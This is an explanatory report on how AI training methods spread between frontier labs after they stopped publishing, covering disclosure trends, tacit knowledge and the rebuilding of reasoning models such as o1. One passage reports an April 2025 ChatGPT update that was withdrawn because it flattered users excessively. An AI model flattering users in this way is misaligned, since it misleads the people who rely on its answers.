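# How AI training techniques spread between frontier labs after the labs stop publishing

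## What labs used to publish, and what they now keep secret

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi in China and Mistral in France are close behind, and they let anyone download at least some of their models. Until about 2022, the leading labs published papers describing how they trained their models. They now mostly keep their methods secret, but rivals still often match a lab's breakthrough within months.

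How rival labs catch up is hard to establish. Anyone can measure the capability lag, the time between one lab's model reaching a given score on a test and another lab's model matching it. But this doesn't directly reveal the second lab's methods, because that lab may have used different techniques or spent more on computing. The diffusion lag, the time between one lab's first use of a technique and another lab's, depends on facts that both companies keep private. Most evidence about it is indirect and comes from papers, press reports and former staff.

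### What there is to know about training a model

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the long first stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly at each step to make the right prediction more likely. In post-training, the lab shapes the model's behaviour and skills by training it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, or on problems whose solutions a program can check. Inference is the use of the finished model, and a lab can improve performance here too by allowing more computation before each answer. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from what labs do after pretraining, including the extra computation at inference,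 though more computing power in pretraining still helps.

In March 2022, labs published a discovery about each stage. In pretraining, DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words), beat its 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, trained on 300 billion tokens, with about the same amount of computation. In post-training, OpenAI developed InstructGPT by having contractors rank alternative answers, training a second model to predict the rankings, and tuning the language model towards answers with a high predicted rank. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. At inference, Google researchers had a model work through the same maths problem many times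 and took the most common final answer. This raised the score of Google's PaLM model on a set of school maths problems from under 57% to over 74% without changing the model's weights.

Such discoveries are algorithmic insights: techniques, methods or pieces of design know-how that materially improve an AI system, as distinct from the computing power, the data and the trained model. Labs often express the worth of an insight as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the computing power needed for a given level of performance:

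$$M = \frac{C_{\text{without}}}{C_{\text{with}}}$$

If a lab needs $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to reach some score, and $4 \times 10^{24}$ with a new technique, the multiplier is 2.5. Effective compute is the computing power used multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the technique helps this lab about as much as having 2.5 times as many chips. Small gains compound, so three techniques with multipliers of 1.3 each give about 2.2 together if they don't overlap, though in practice they often do.

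A training recipe is the full set of choices that produces a model: architecture, data mix, order of training stages, settings and fixes. It includes a great many decisions, so it takes much longer to describe than a single insight like Chinchilla's, which fits in one sentence. Some of the skill in carrying out a recipe is never written down.

### From open papers to closed ones

The best-known paper of the open period is Google's *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models since. The paper gave the layer sizes, the training schedule and the hardware (eight chips, which trained the larger model in three and a half days). OpenAI built its GPT series on that design. Its GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, listed the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for eight sizes of model, along with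 the share of each text source in the training mix.

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. It sold access through an API, which let customers query the model without having a copy of it. But EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, was still able to use settings from the GPT-3 paper for its 2022 model, GPT-NeoX-20B, because OpenAI had published them. EleutherAI could not afford to search for its own.

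The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 marks the shift towards secrecy. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict text and then shaped by human feedback. It withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, data make-up and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, as Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* recounts. He argued that if AI is going to become extremely potent, giving it away is dangerous and makes no sense.

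Google had restricted publication for commercial reasons a few weeks earlier. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told his division that they could now publish papers only after the work had gone into products, according to a Washington Post report excerpted on Slashdot, which relied on two people with knowledge of the meeting. Dean's reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading Google's papers. He was defending a new restriction, so his claim about a rival deserves some skepticism, although the transformer is a fair example of what he meant.

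A year later, secrecy had spread. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) recalled asking the head of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries. The executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Anthropic told him it would keep publishing all its safety research but withhold findings on capabilities. Meta was then the only large American company still sharing its methods.

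In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had further restricted publication of its research. The newspaper had interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. If rivals match breakthroughs within months, a paper delayed by six months may contain little they don't already know. The review also seems to have held back more than techniques. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers'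 claim that managers withheld results unflattering to Google's own models, and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

Current and former Meta employees told CNBC in May 2025 that the company had sidelined FAIR, its fundamental research unit, and prioritised resources for the group that built its products. A Meta spokesperson said the company's commitment to FAIR remained strong.

### Why a company would publish at all

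For a long time, it was rational for companies to publish methods that their competitors could use. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) collects the reasons from the economics of innovation. Publishing a paper signals that a company has know-how beyond what the paper contains, which helps with recruiting and fundraising. It also supports marketing and can stop a competitor from patenting the idea. But companies also want to limit what economists call knowledge spillovers, the benefits that others get from research they did not pay for.

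Recruitment was probably the main reason labs published. Companies spent a decade luring academics with high pay and, as Albergotti notes, the promise that they could keep publishing. A researcher with no published papers has little to show a future employer, so a lab that banned publication would have lost talent. Publishing also made a lab's claims more credible, because outsiders had few ways to check a result unless the authors explained how they had obtained it.

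After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, labs had more to lose from publishing and less to gain. ChatGPT showed that a language model could be a mass product, so helping a competitor could lose a lab more business. Labs had less need for papers to make their claims believable once millions of people could try the models themselves. Copyright holders have also sued several developers, which gives labs a reason to keep their training data secret, because a list of training texts may be used as evidence against them.

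None of this forces a company to be secretive. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note that IBM disclosed nearly everything they asked about, and conclude that organisational choice explains much of the variation between companies. Companies also seem to keep more secret when the information is more valuable. IBM put the total cost of its scored model at about $10 million, a small sum in this industry, and it sells to businesses that may value documentation. Wan and colleagues also observe that developers are most opaque about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

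### What each developer discloses

The Index is the most systematic record of disclosure by company. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 of which cover the data, computing power, methods and cost involved in making the model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The December 2025 edition covers flagship models from the middle of that year, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented it as the current edition in mid-October 2026. The scores measure only disclosure, so a low-scoring developer's techniques may still spread quickly by other routes.

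The percentages below, from Wan and colleagues, are the shares of indicators each developer satisfied in five areas. "Model information" includes size and architecture.

| Developer and model | Weights | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute | Model information | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 60% |
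| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% | 0% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal about risk. The document that each company releases with a new model, usually called a system card, covers safety tests and safeguards at length but contains almost nothing about how to build the model. Google's documentation has been thinner. It released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, then published a six-page one three weeks later (Fortune, 2025). xAI scored 14 out of 100 overall, tied for last with the image company Midjourney.

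The fall in the average from 58 is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. Also, only 30% of the companies they approached filed a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. The indicators on training stages and objectives are a better guide because they stayed largely the same. About half of the companies met them in 2025, fewer than in earlier editions, though the set of companies had changed too. Some companies clearly disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stated how much computing power it used to build its model, but in 2025 it did not.

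Meta and Mistral, two developers known for openness, had the largest drops in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta fell 29 points and Mistral 37. Mistral's drop partly reflects the choice of model, since the team scored Medium 3, which is available only through an API, and Mistral filed no report that year. DeepSeek scored 32 points and Alibaba 26, but both were new to the Index, so it cannot yet show whether they are becoming less transparent.

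### Weights without the recipe

A lab can release a model's weights without releasing the recipe for training it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, adapt it and see its architecture, but the download does not include the training data, the order in which the lab used it, the training settings or the failed experiments. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral those of Large 4 in early November 2026. Neither release alone is enough for a competitor to learn how to train such a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

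Several Chinese labs stand out for publishing papers alongside their models' weights. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 described a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights during training) that kept training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. Xiaomi's report on MiMo-7B, from the same year, described a three-stage data mix and a post-training set of 130,000 maths and programming problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek explained the method behind its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and former Meta employees told CNBC that Meta quickly put some of DeepSeek's techniques into Llama 4, which came out that April. Their account concerns techniques, whereas most evidence concerns capabilities, and it suggests that a published method can reach a competitor's product in about three months.

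These papers still leave out much of what others would need to train the same models. DeepSeek and Alibaba each met only one of the five indicators on data properties, the one for data size. Of the thirteen companies in the Index, only IBM released code that others could use to train its model. A public consortium in Switzerland also published its training code, along with the weights and data, for a national model it built on public supercomputers.

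In 2020 OpenAI published much of GPT-3's training recipe but kept the weights, whereas open releases in 2026 usually include the weights but omit much of the recipe. The omitted parts are the valuable ones to a rival frontier lab, because it already has strong models.

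## What cannot be written down: tacit knowledge, research taste and vibes

A complete written training recipe can still fail at another lab because some of the work depends on skills that people use but can't fully describe. This is called tacit knowledge, and it usually passes between people who work together. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognising a face. People can pick out a friend in a crowd at once but can't say how, and a list of the friend's features would not help a stranger much.

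### Lasers, sapphire and bombs

Sociologists later went into laboratories to see how much this matters when one group tries to copy another. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a new gas laser, from a Canadian defence laboratory to Britain. The Canadians had the laser working in early 1968 and kept it classified for two years before announcing it. Eighteen months later, in the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The device was small and cost at most about £2,000, and anyone who had already made the simpler version could make another in a few days.

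Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. People who knew all the details but had never built the laser could not teach others to build one.

Some of the gap was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The builders also did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group built a working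 laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins chose a new, experimental field partly because it suited his argument, and he accepted that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading anything. One British and one French group were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced version of the laser. His study is therefore good evidence that papers alone were not enough to copy the laser, but weak evidence that a lack of contact would have held back a strong rival for long.

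A lack of contact seems to have mattered more in the case Collins (2001) describes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported sapphire crystals with a quality factor (a measure of how slowly a crystal's ringing dies away) of up to 400 million. Western laboratories never got above about 50 million. The hard part was hanging the crystal from a thread that drained almost none of its energy. A Glasgow group exchanged week-long visits with the Moscow team in 1998 and still failed. It first measured more than 100 million in June 1999, after another week with the same Russian physicist in the room. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had been passed on. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, since some Western physicists had also suspected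 that the Russians had better crystals.

Skill that exists only in people can also disappear with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to the atomic bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, as MacKenzie and Spinardi explained in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* They also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing skills explain only some of that time. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the bomb it was copying. Los Alamos had employed several thousand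 people, and a handful of veterans could probably have taken with them only part of what the whole staff knew.

American weapons designers told the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi that their simulation programs, some up to a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the country. If they retired without successors, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, later builders would have to reinvent the weapon more than copy it. But they thought people willing to take short cuts could still build a crude device fairly quickly. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers at the American weapons laboratories say that simulations and smaller experiments now build and test judgement, as nuclear explosions once did, though others dispute this.

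### Where the skill lies in training a model

Training a model is mostly done in software, which anyone with access can copy perfectly. Copying a file of settings takes none of the manual skill needed to hang a crystal properly. AI is therefore a weaker example of tacit knowledge than laser-building, since a lab's code already records much of what a physicist would have to demonstrate by hand. The remaining skill is in deciding what to put in the files and what to do when the results look strange.

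A team first chooses the training settings, which researchers call hyperparameters. The most important is probably the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. If the rate is too high, the model's errors shoot up and training collapses, while a rate that is too low wastes computing power. No formula gives the best value for a new design, so teams train many small models, look for a pattern and extend it to the large one. They need experience to know which settings are worth testing and when a pattern is reliable enough to risk millions of dollars on.

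Publishing the settings saves others some of this search. In 2022, a researcher who had studied nine models similar to GPT-3 estimated that the search took roughly 16% of all the computing a lab used for such a model, and that settings published for other models would have covered about half of it. Having GPT-3's own settings would therefore have saved the remaining 8%, or about $440,000 on a $6 million project. The researcher's 90% range for this saving was 1% to 20%, and the figures rested on personal judgement and the view of one expert at an AI company. They are also dated, since they cover only pretraining and labs now make many more choices in post-training. But even a 20% saving would not determine whether a rich company could build the model.

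Engineers then have to notice when a run is going wrong. The best public record of this is the logbook that Meta released in May 2022 with OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3. OpenAI's paper describes GPT-3's learning rate as rising briefly and then declining smoothly over a long period, whereas OPT-175B's dropped suddenly many times because the team kept intervening to lower it.

Meta trained the model on 992 chips for about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Several times, the model's error suddenly climbed, and the engineers went back to a copy saved before the trouble, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. They had noticed that when the error climbed, a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero collapsed, and the signals in the network's last layer grew sharply. So they looked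 for a copy in which the scaling factor had not collapsed and after which the signals would settle down. They also tried a simpler rule for adjusting the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back.

A paper that reported only the planned settings would have left all of this out. Once Meta published the fixes, they were no longer tacit in the sense that anyone could read them. But the next model will have a different size and run on different chips, so it will probably fail in different ways. A logbook is less help in judging whether an odd wobble in a curve is harmless or the start of a collapse. Engineers learn to judge that by watching runs with people who have seen many.

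Labs also need judgement to predict which results from small experiments will hold at large scale. They try most ideas on small models because a full run costs too much to repeat, but some improvements shrink or vanish as the model grows. A lab can follow up only a few of its results, so a researcher who guesses well saves it a lot of computing power.

Judging data has become harder as training has changed. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, made this point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In pretraining, he said, a lab needs all the data it can get, so it does not have to think hard about what to include. In reinforcement learning, where the model practises on tasks and a program scores its attempts, the lab has to invent the tasks. Sutskever had heard that every company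 has teams doing this. He suspected that they often take inspiration from public tests, which would produce models with excellent scores but disappointing performance at real work. If he is right, a lab with good judgement about tasks has an advantage that benchmark scores partly hide.

### Research taste

Research taste is a researcher's trained judgement of which ideas will work and which results to trust. Sutskever, who worked on several of the field's best-known results, told Patel that he looks for beauty, simplicity and "correct inspiration from the brain". He counts the artificial neuron as correct inspiration because the brain has a great many neurons, which suggests that they matter, while the brain's folds probably don't. When an idea has all these qualities, they support what he calls a "top-down belief" that something like it has to work.

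This belief matters most when an experiment contradicts it. Researchers who always trust the data will abandon a correct idea whenever a bug spoils the result, because they can't see the bug in the data. A researcher with a strong prior belief keeps debugging. The Glasgow physicists had a similar belief. After a few days in Moscow they were convinced that the Russian results were real, although they had not seen a high reading there, and that conviction kept them going through months of failure.

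It is hard to know how much weight to give such accounts. Sutskever was describing himself, and he said other people do it differently. The same stubbornness leads researchers to spend a year on an idea that never works, and interviewers rarely ask those researchers about their taste. A fair test would record researchers' predictions before the experiments and count how often each researcher was right. A lab could do this internally, but outsiders mainly see the successes.

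Taste is also only partly tacit. A researcher can state a preference for simple methods, as Sutskever did, but a reader still won't know which of two simple methods the researcher would choose. A rival therefore learns much less from hearing the principle than from hiring the researcher.

### Two meanings of "vibes"

Researchers use "vibes" for a judgement that they can't yet justify. They often use the word when discussing a model's character, such as whether it is warm, evasive, tiresome or too eager to please. Standard tests measure these qualities badly, so people at the labs spend hours talking to each new model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".

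In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. The company later explained that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers' unease was better evidence than the measurements, though companies rarely publish accounts of hunches that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI then said it would add tests for flattery to its release process. Collins describes the same shift from tacit to written knowledge in physics, where scientists who come to understand a habit can write it down and pass it on without meeting.

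"Vibes" can also mean the mood and rumour that influence where researchers look. Sutskever argued that after GPT-3 everyone knew what to do next because of a single word, "scaling". As the head of an AI company, he was himself forming a view of his competitors' methods partly from social media. In the Patel interview he said that, judging by what people wrote on Twitter, Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, and that labs were now spending more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. He hedged these remarks, which are evidence of what he believed but don't establish what Google did.

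Even a vague rumour can save a lab a lot of work. Suppose a lab has ten equally promising directions, only one of which works, and tests them one at a time. On average it will find the right one on its fifth or sixth attempt:

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 10}{10} = 5.5$$

If a reliable rumour narrows the choice to two options, the average number of attempts falls to 1.5. The lab still has to work out the method itself, and a false rumour could lead it to try the wrong option.

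### Are the valuable secrets ideas or engineering?

People in the industry disagree about what a lab most needs to protect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the real secrets are in engineering implementation more than in ideas. If so, a rival who learned the idea would still have most of the work to do. Amodei is describing his own company's secrets, and outsiders can't check his claim.

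*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held in May 2025 with 20 specialists in AI research and security. Participants said that some of the most transformative insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party. The report gives the attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer as an example of a compact idea with enormous value. The participants were offering opinions about what could leak, and Google published the transformer openly, so the example shows only that a very valuable idea can be compact.

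The RAND team describes an insight by six properties, which help to show where the two claims apply. Size is how much information the insight contains. Access is the number of people who need it to do their jobs. Medium is where it is kept, such as code, documents or somebody's head. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product. Transferability is how well it works on other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before others find it or something better replaces it. The table applies these properties to a compact idea, the kind the workshop participants had in mind, and to a large engineering system, which fits Amodei's claim better.

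| Property | Compact idea | Engineering system |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few sentences or lines of code | Tens of thousands of lines, plus many fixes |
| Access | A small team may be enough | Many engineers, each knowing a part |
| Medium | Memory, conversation, a short document | Code, internal guides and working habits |
| Observability | Varies: users can see that a model reasons at length, but not a subtle training trick | Mostly hidden, apart from hints in speed and price |
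| Transferability | Often high | Lower, because it suits one lab's chips and software |
| Shelf life | Often short once rivals know where to look | Longer, if the lab keeps updating it |

The two claims are compatible, because one is about what leaks easily and the other is about what is hard to rebuild. Amodei has made both points. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. Many insights are both easy to leak and hard to rebuild. A new way of scoring a model's answers may take one sentence to explain and months of engineering to run on thousands of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen recipe is of little use to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A leaked sentence therefore helps another frontier lab far more than a newcomer.

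### Whether money can replace know-how

The history of GPT-3's imitators suggests that a lab without the original developer's tacit knowledge can usually still match its model, but has to spend more to do so. When Meta built OPT-175B, it had GPT-3's published settings but not the people who had trained it, and it reached roughly the same performance by running into problems and fixing them. The researcher who estimated the value of the settings put Meta's total computing bill at about $6 million, of which the final run cost $1.7 million. The other 70% or so went on preliminary experiments, failed attempts and evaluation. Because Meta rebuilt much of the know-how for itself, OPT-175B is evidence that a lab can match a rival's capability, but not that OpenAI's unwritten techniques reached Meta.

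How much time a lab loses when others don't publish depends on its experience. The same researcher guessed that, had OpenAI published its training code, the volunteers at EleutherAI would have saved about two months on their smaller model, while Meta would have saved about two weeks on OPT-175B. Meta already had more engineers who could write such code. EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3 and stopped at a model about a ninth of the size. But it lacked computing power as well as experience, so we can't tell from this case which of the two held it back.

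Know-how also becomes easier to acquire over time, so later labs avoid some of the failures that earlier labs had. Collins notes that a difficult procedure can become routine when someone packages it in a form that others can use without understanding it. In AI training, splitting one model across thousands of chips was once a rare skill, but Nvidia and Microsoft released free software for it, which both EleutherAI and Meta used.

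The cost is much higher at the frontier than it was for OPT-175B. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts cited by the RAND team put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware served many projects, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the cost of tacit knowledge. But a company with only $5.6 million and DeepSeek's paper could not have expected to get the same result.

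People mostly remember the successes, which may make money look like a better substitute for know-how than it is. Collins mentions a British group that built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run and gave up. AI companies seldom publicise such failures. Still, a frontier lab that lacks a rival's know-how can pay for more failed runs, or hire someone who has already been through them. It loses time either way, and how much depends on whether it already knows the method works.

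## Rebuilding a method from the news that it works: reasoning models

A lab's managers won't fund a series of failed training runs unless they believe that one will eventually succeed. An existence proof, a public result showing that something can be done but not how, can convince them. Suppose an attempt at a new method costs $20 million in computing power and salaries, and a working version would be worth $100 million. If managers put the chance of success at 10%, the expected return is $10 million, so they should turn the project down. If a rival then demonstrates the method and they raise the chance to 80%, the expected return is $80 million and they should start at once, even though their engineers know no more than before about how to make it work.

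The news also changes how a team reacts to failure. Sutskever relied on his own taste to decide when to keep debugging a failed experiment. Once a team knows a rival has succeeded, it has a reason to keep debugging even if it has less confidence in its taste.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI trends, compares rebuilding a method after learning that it works to running the four-minute mile, which a second runner broke within weeks of the first. But the essay adds that even a lab that understood a rival's innovation on the day of its release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival kept improving.

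### A first case from biology

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It won an international contest by a wide margin in November 2020, but DeepMind did not publish a full description until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a team led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which it had built within about seven months of DeepMind's result.

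As Epoch AI understands it, the academics knew the general design of AlphaFold 2, including its kind of input and main types of component, but not the detailed architecture, what DeepMind had trained it to optimise, or its other training innovations. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, against about 90% for AlphaFold 2, and probably needed about half the computing power. The team knew more than just that AlphaFold 2 worked, and it recovered most of the capability. This is good evidence that a rough outline can be enough to get a similar result, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's unpublished techniques had reached anyone else.

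### What OpenAI revealed about o1

The best-documented case among language models is the reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), posted the same day, compared the full o1 with the company's existing model GPT-4o on AIME, an exam for America's strongest high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%.

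Besides scores, OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to make good use of its chain of thought. It also published a few sample chains of thought and graphs showing that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, lists three blog posts, a safety report and user documentation, and calls this a substantial amount of information.

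OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of computing power. It also showed ordinary users only a summary of o1's chains of thought. Its stated reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to monitor chains that it had not trained to look acceptable. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted the decision as a way to stop competitors from training on the chains.

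The basic idea was already public. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published a method called STaR, in which a model wrote out its reasoning and then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. Over the next two years, AI researchers repeatedly discussed reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind the Go program AlphaGo as "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". The o1 researchers recalled doubts inside OpenAI and earlier research that had not worked out. Rivals therefore learned from o1 that a familiar idea worked and how well it worked.

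### How the training works

Reinforcement learning on chains of thought with checkable answers has a simple loop.

1. The lab collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
3. The program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
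4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.
5. The lab repeats this thousands of times with new problems.

If the model is right more often when it checks its work, the training makes checking more common, so nobody has to show the model how to reason.

The fourth step needs a standard for "better". An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do on each problem, and compares each attempt with that prediction. DeepSeek published a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview. GRPO drops the second network and compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

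$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely.

Suppose the model makes five attempts at a hard problem and one is right. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right attempt scores $(1 - 0.2)/0.4 = 2$ and each wrong one scores $(0 - 0.2)/0.4 = -0.5$, so the rare success has the largest effect on the weights. On an easier problem with four right attempts out of five, each right attempt scores only 0.5 and the wrong one scores −2. If all five are right or all are wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A lab therefore needs a large supply of problems that its current model can solve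 some of the time.

Developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per problem than earlier methods because a score is meaningful only relative to the rest of the group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) says that GRPO also keeps PPO's cap on how far one update can change the model.

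### A year of rumours, then ten weeks

| Date | Event | Time since o1-preview | What outsiders learned about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Press reports of Q*, an OpenAI project | | A name and a claim of progress in maths |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO | | The full algorithm, tested on a small maths model |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought, with graphs of the gains |
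| November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 10 weeks | Visible chains of thought, no paper |
| December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 weeks | Visible chains of thought, no recipe |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, on the same day | 19 weeks | Papers on both, and R1's weights |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 weeks | Visible chains of thought, no recipe |

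These are release dates, so they are evidence about the capability lag. The diffusion lag could be much shorter or longer. Epoch AI repeats hearsay that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic had a working version about five months before it released one, though a small internal version is much easier to build than a product.

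The choice of starting date matters even more. Jerry Tworek worked on the research known first as Q-Star, then as Strawberry and finally as o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Buck and Anders conclude in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a Redwood Research essay, that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. Counting from November 2023, DeepSeek took a year to release a comparable model.

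Competitors had learned from press reports in 2023 that OpenAI was excited about something to do with maths, yet none of them released a similar model before o1. They may have doubted that the results were good enough to justify a large project until they could test the model themselves. Buck and Anders have also heard, again second-hand, that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the technique. If so, OpenAI did not realise how much its rivals would gain from seeing that the method worked.

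Secrecy may not explain the whole year, since some labs may not have had a good enough starting model in 2023. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* says this training needs a very strong starting model that can handle long texts, and suggests that part of DeepSeek's approach would probably have failed on older models.

### Wrong guesses about o1

In the months after the release, outsiders tried to work out what OpenAI had done. *o1 a technical primer*, posted on a forum for AI safety research, describes four hypotheses. The model might generate many attempts and learn from the right ones. A second network might grade each step of the reasoning. The system might search through a tree of possible next steps, as AlphaGo does with moves. Or it might train on examples of mistakes followed by corrections. The primer presents these as compatible interpretations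 and says OpenAI's training was probably more complicated than the simplest of them would suggest.

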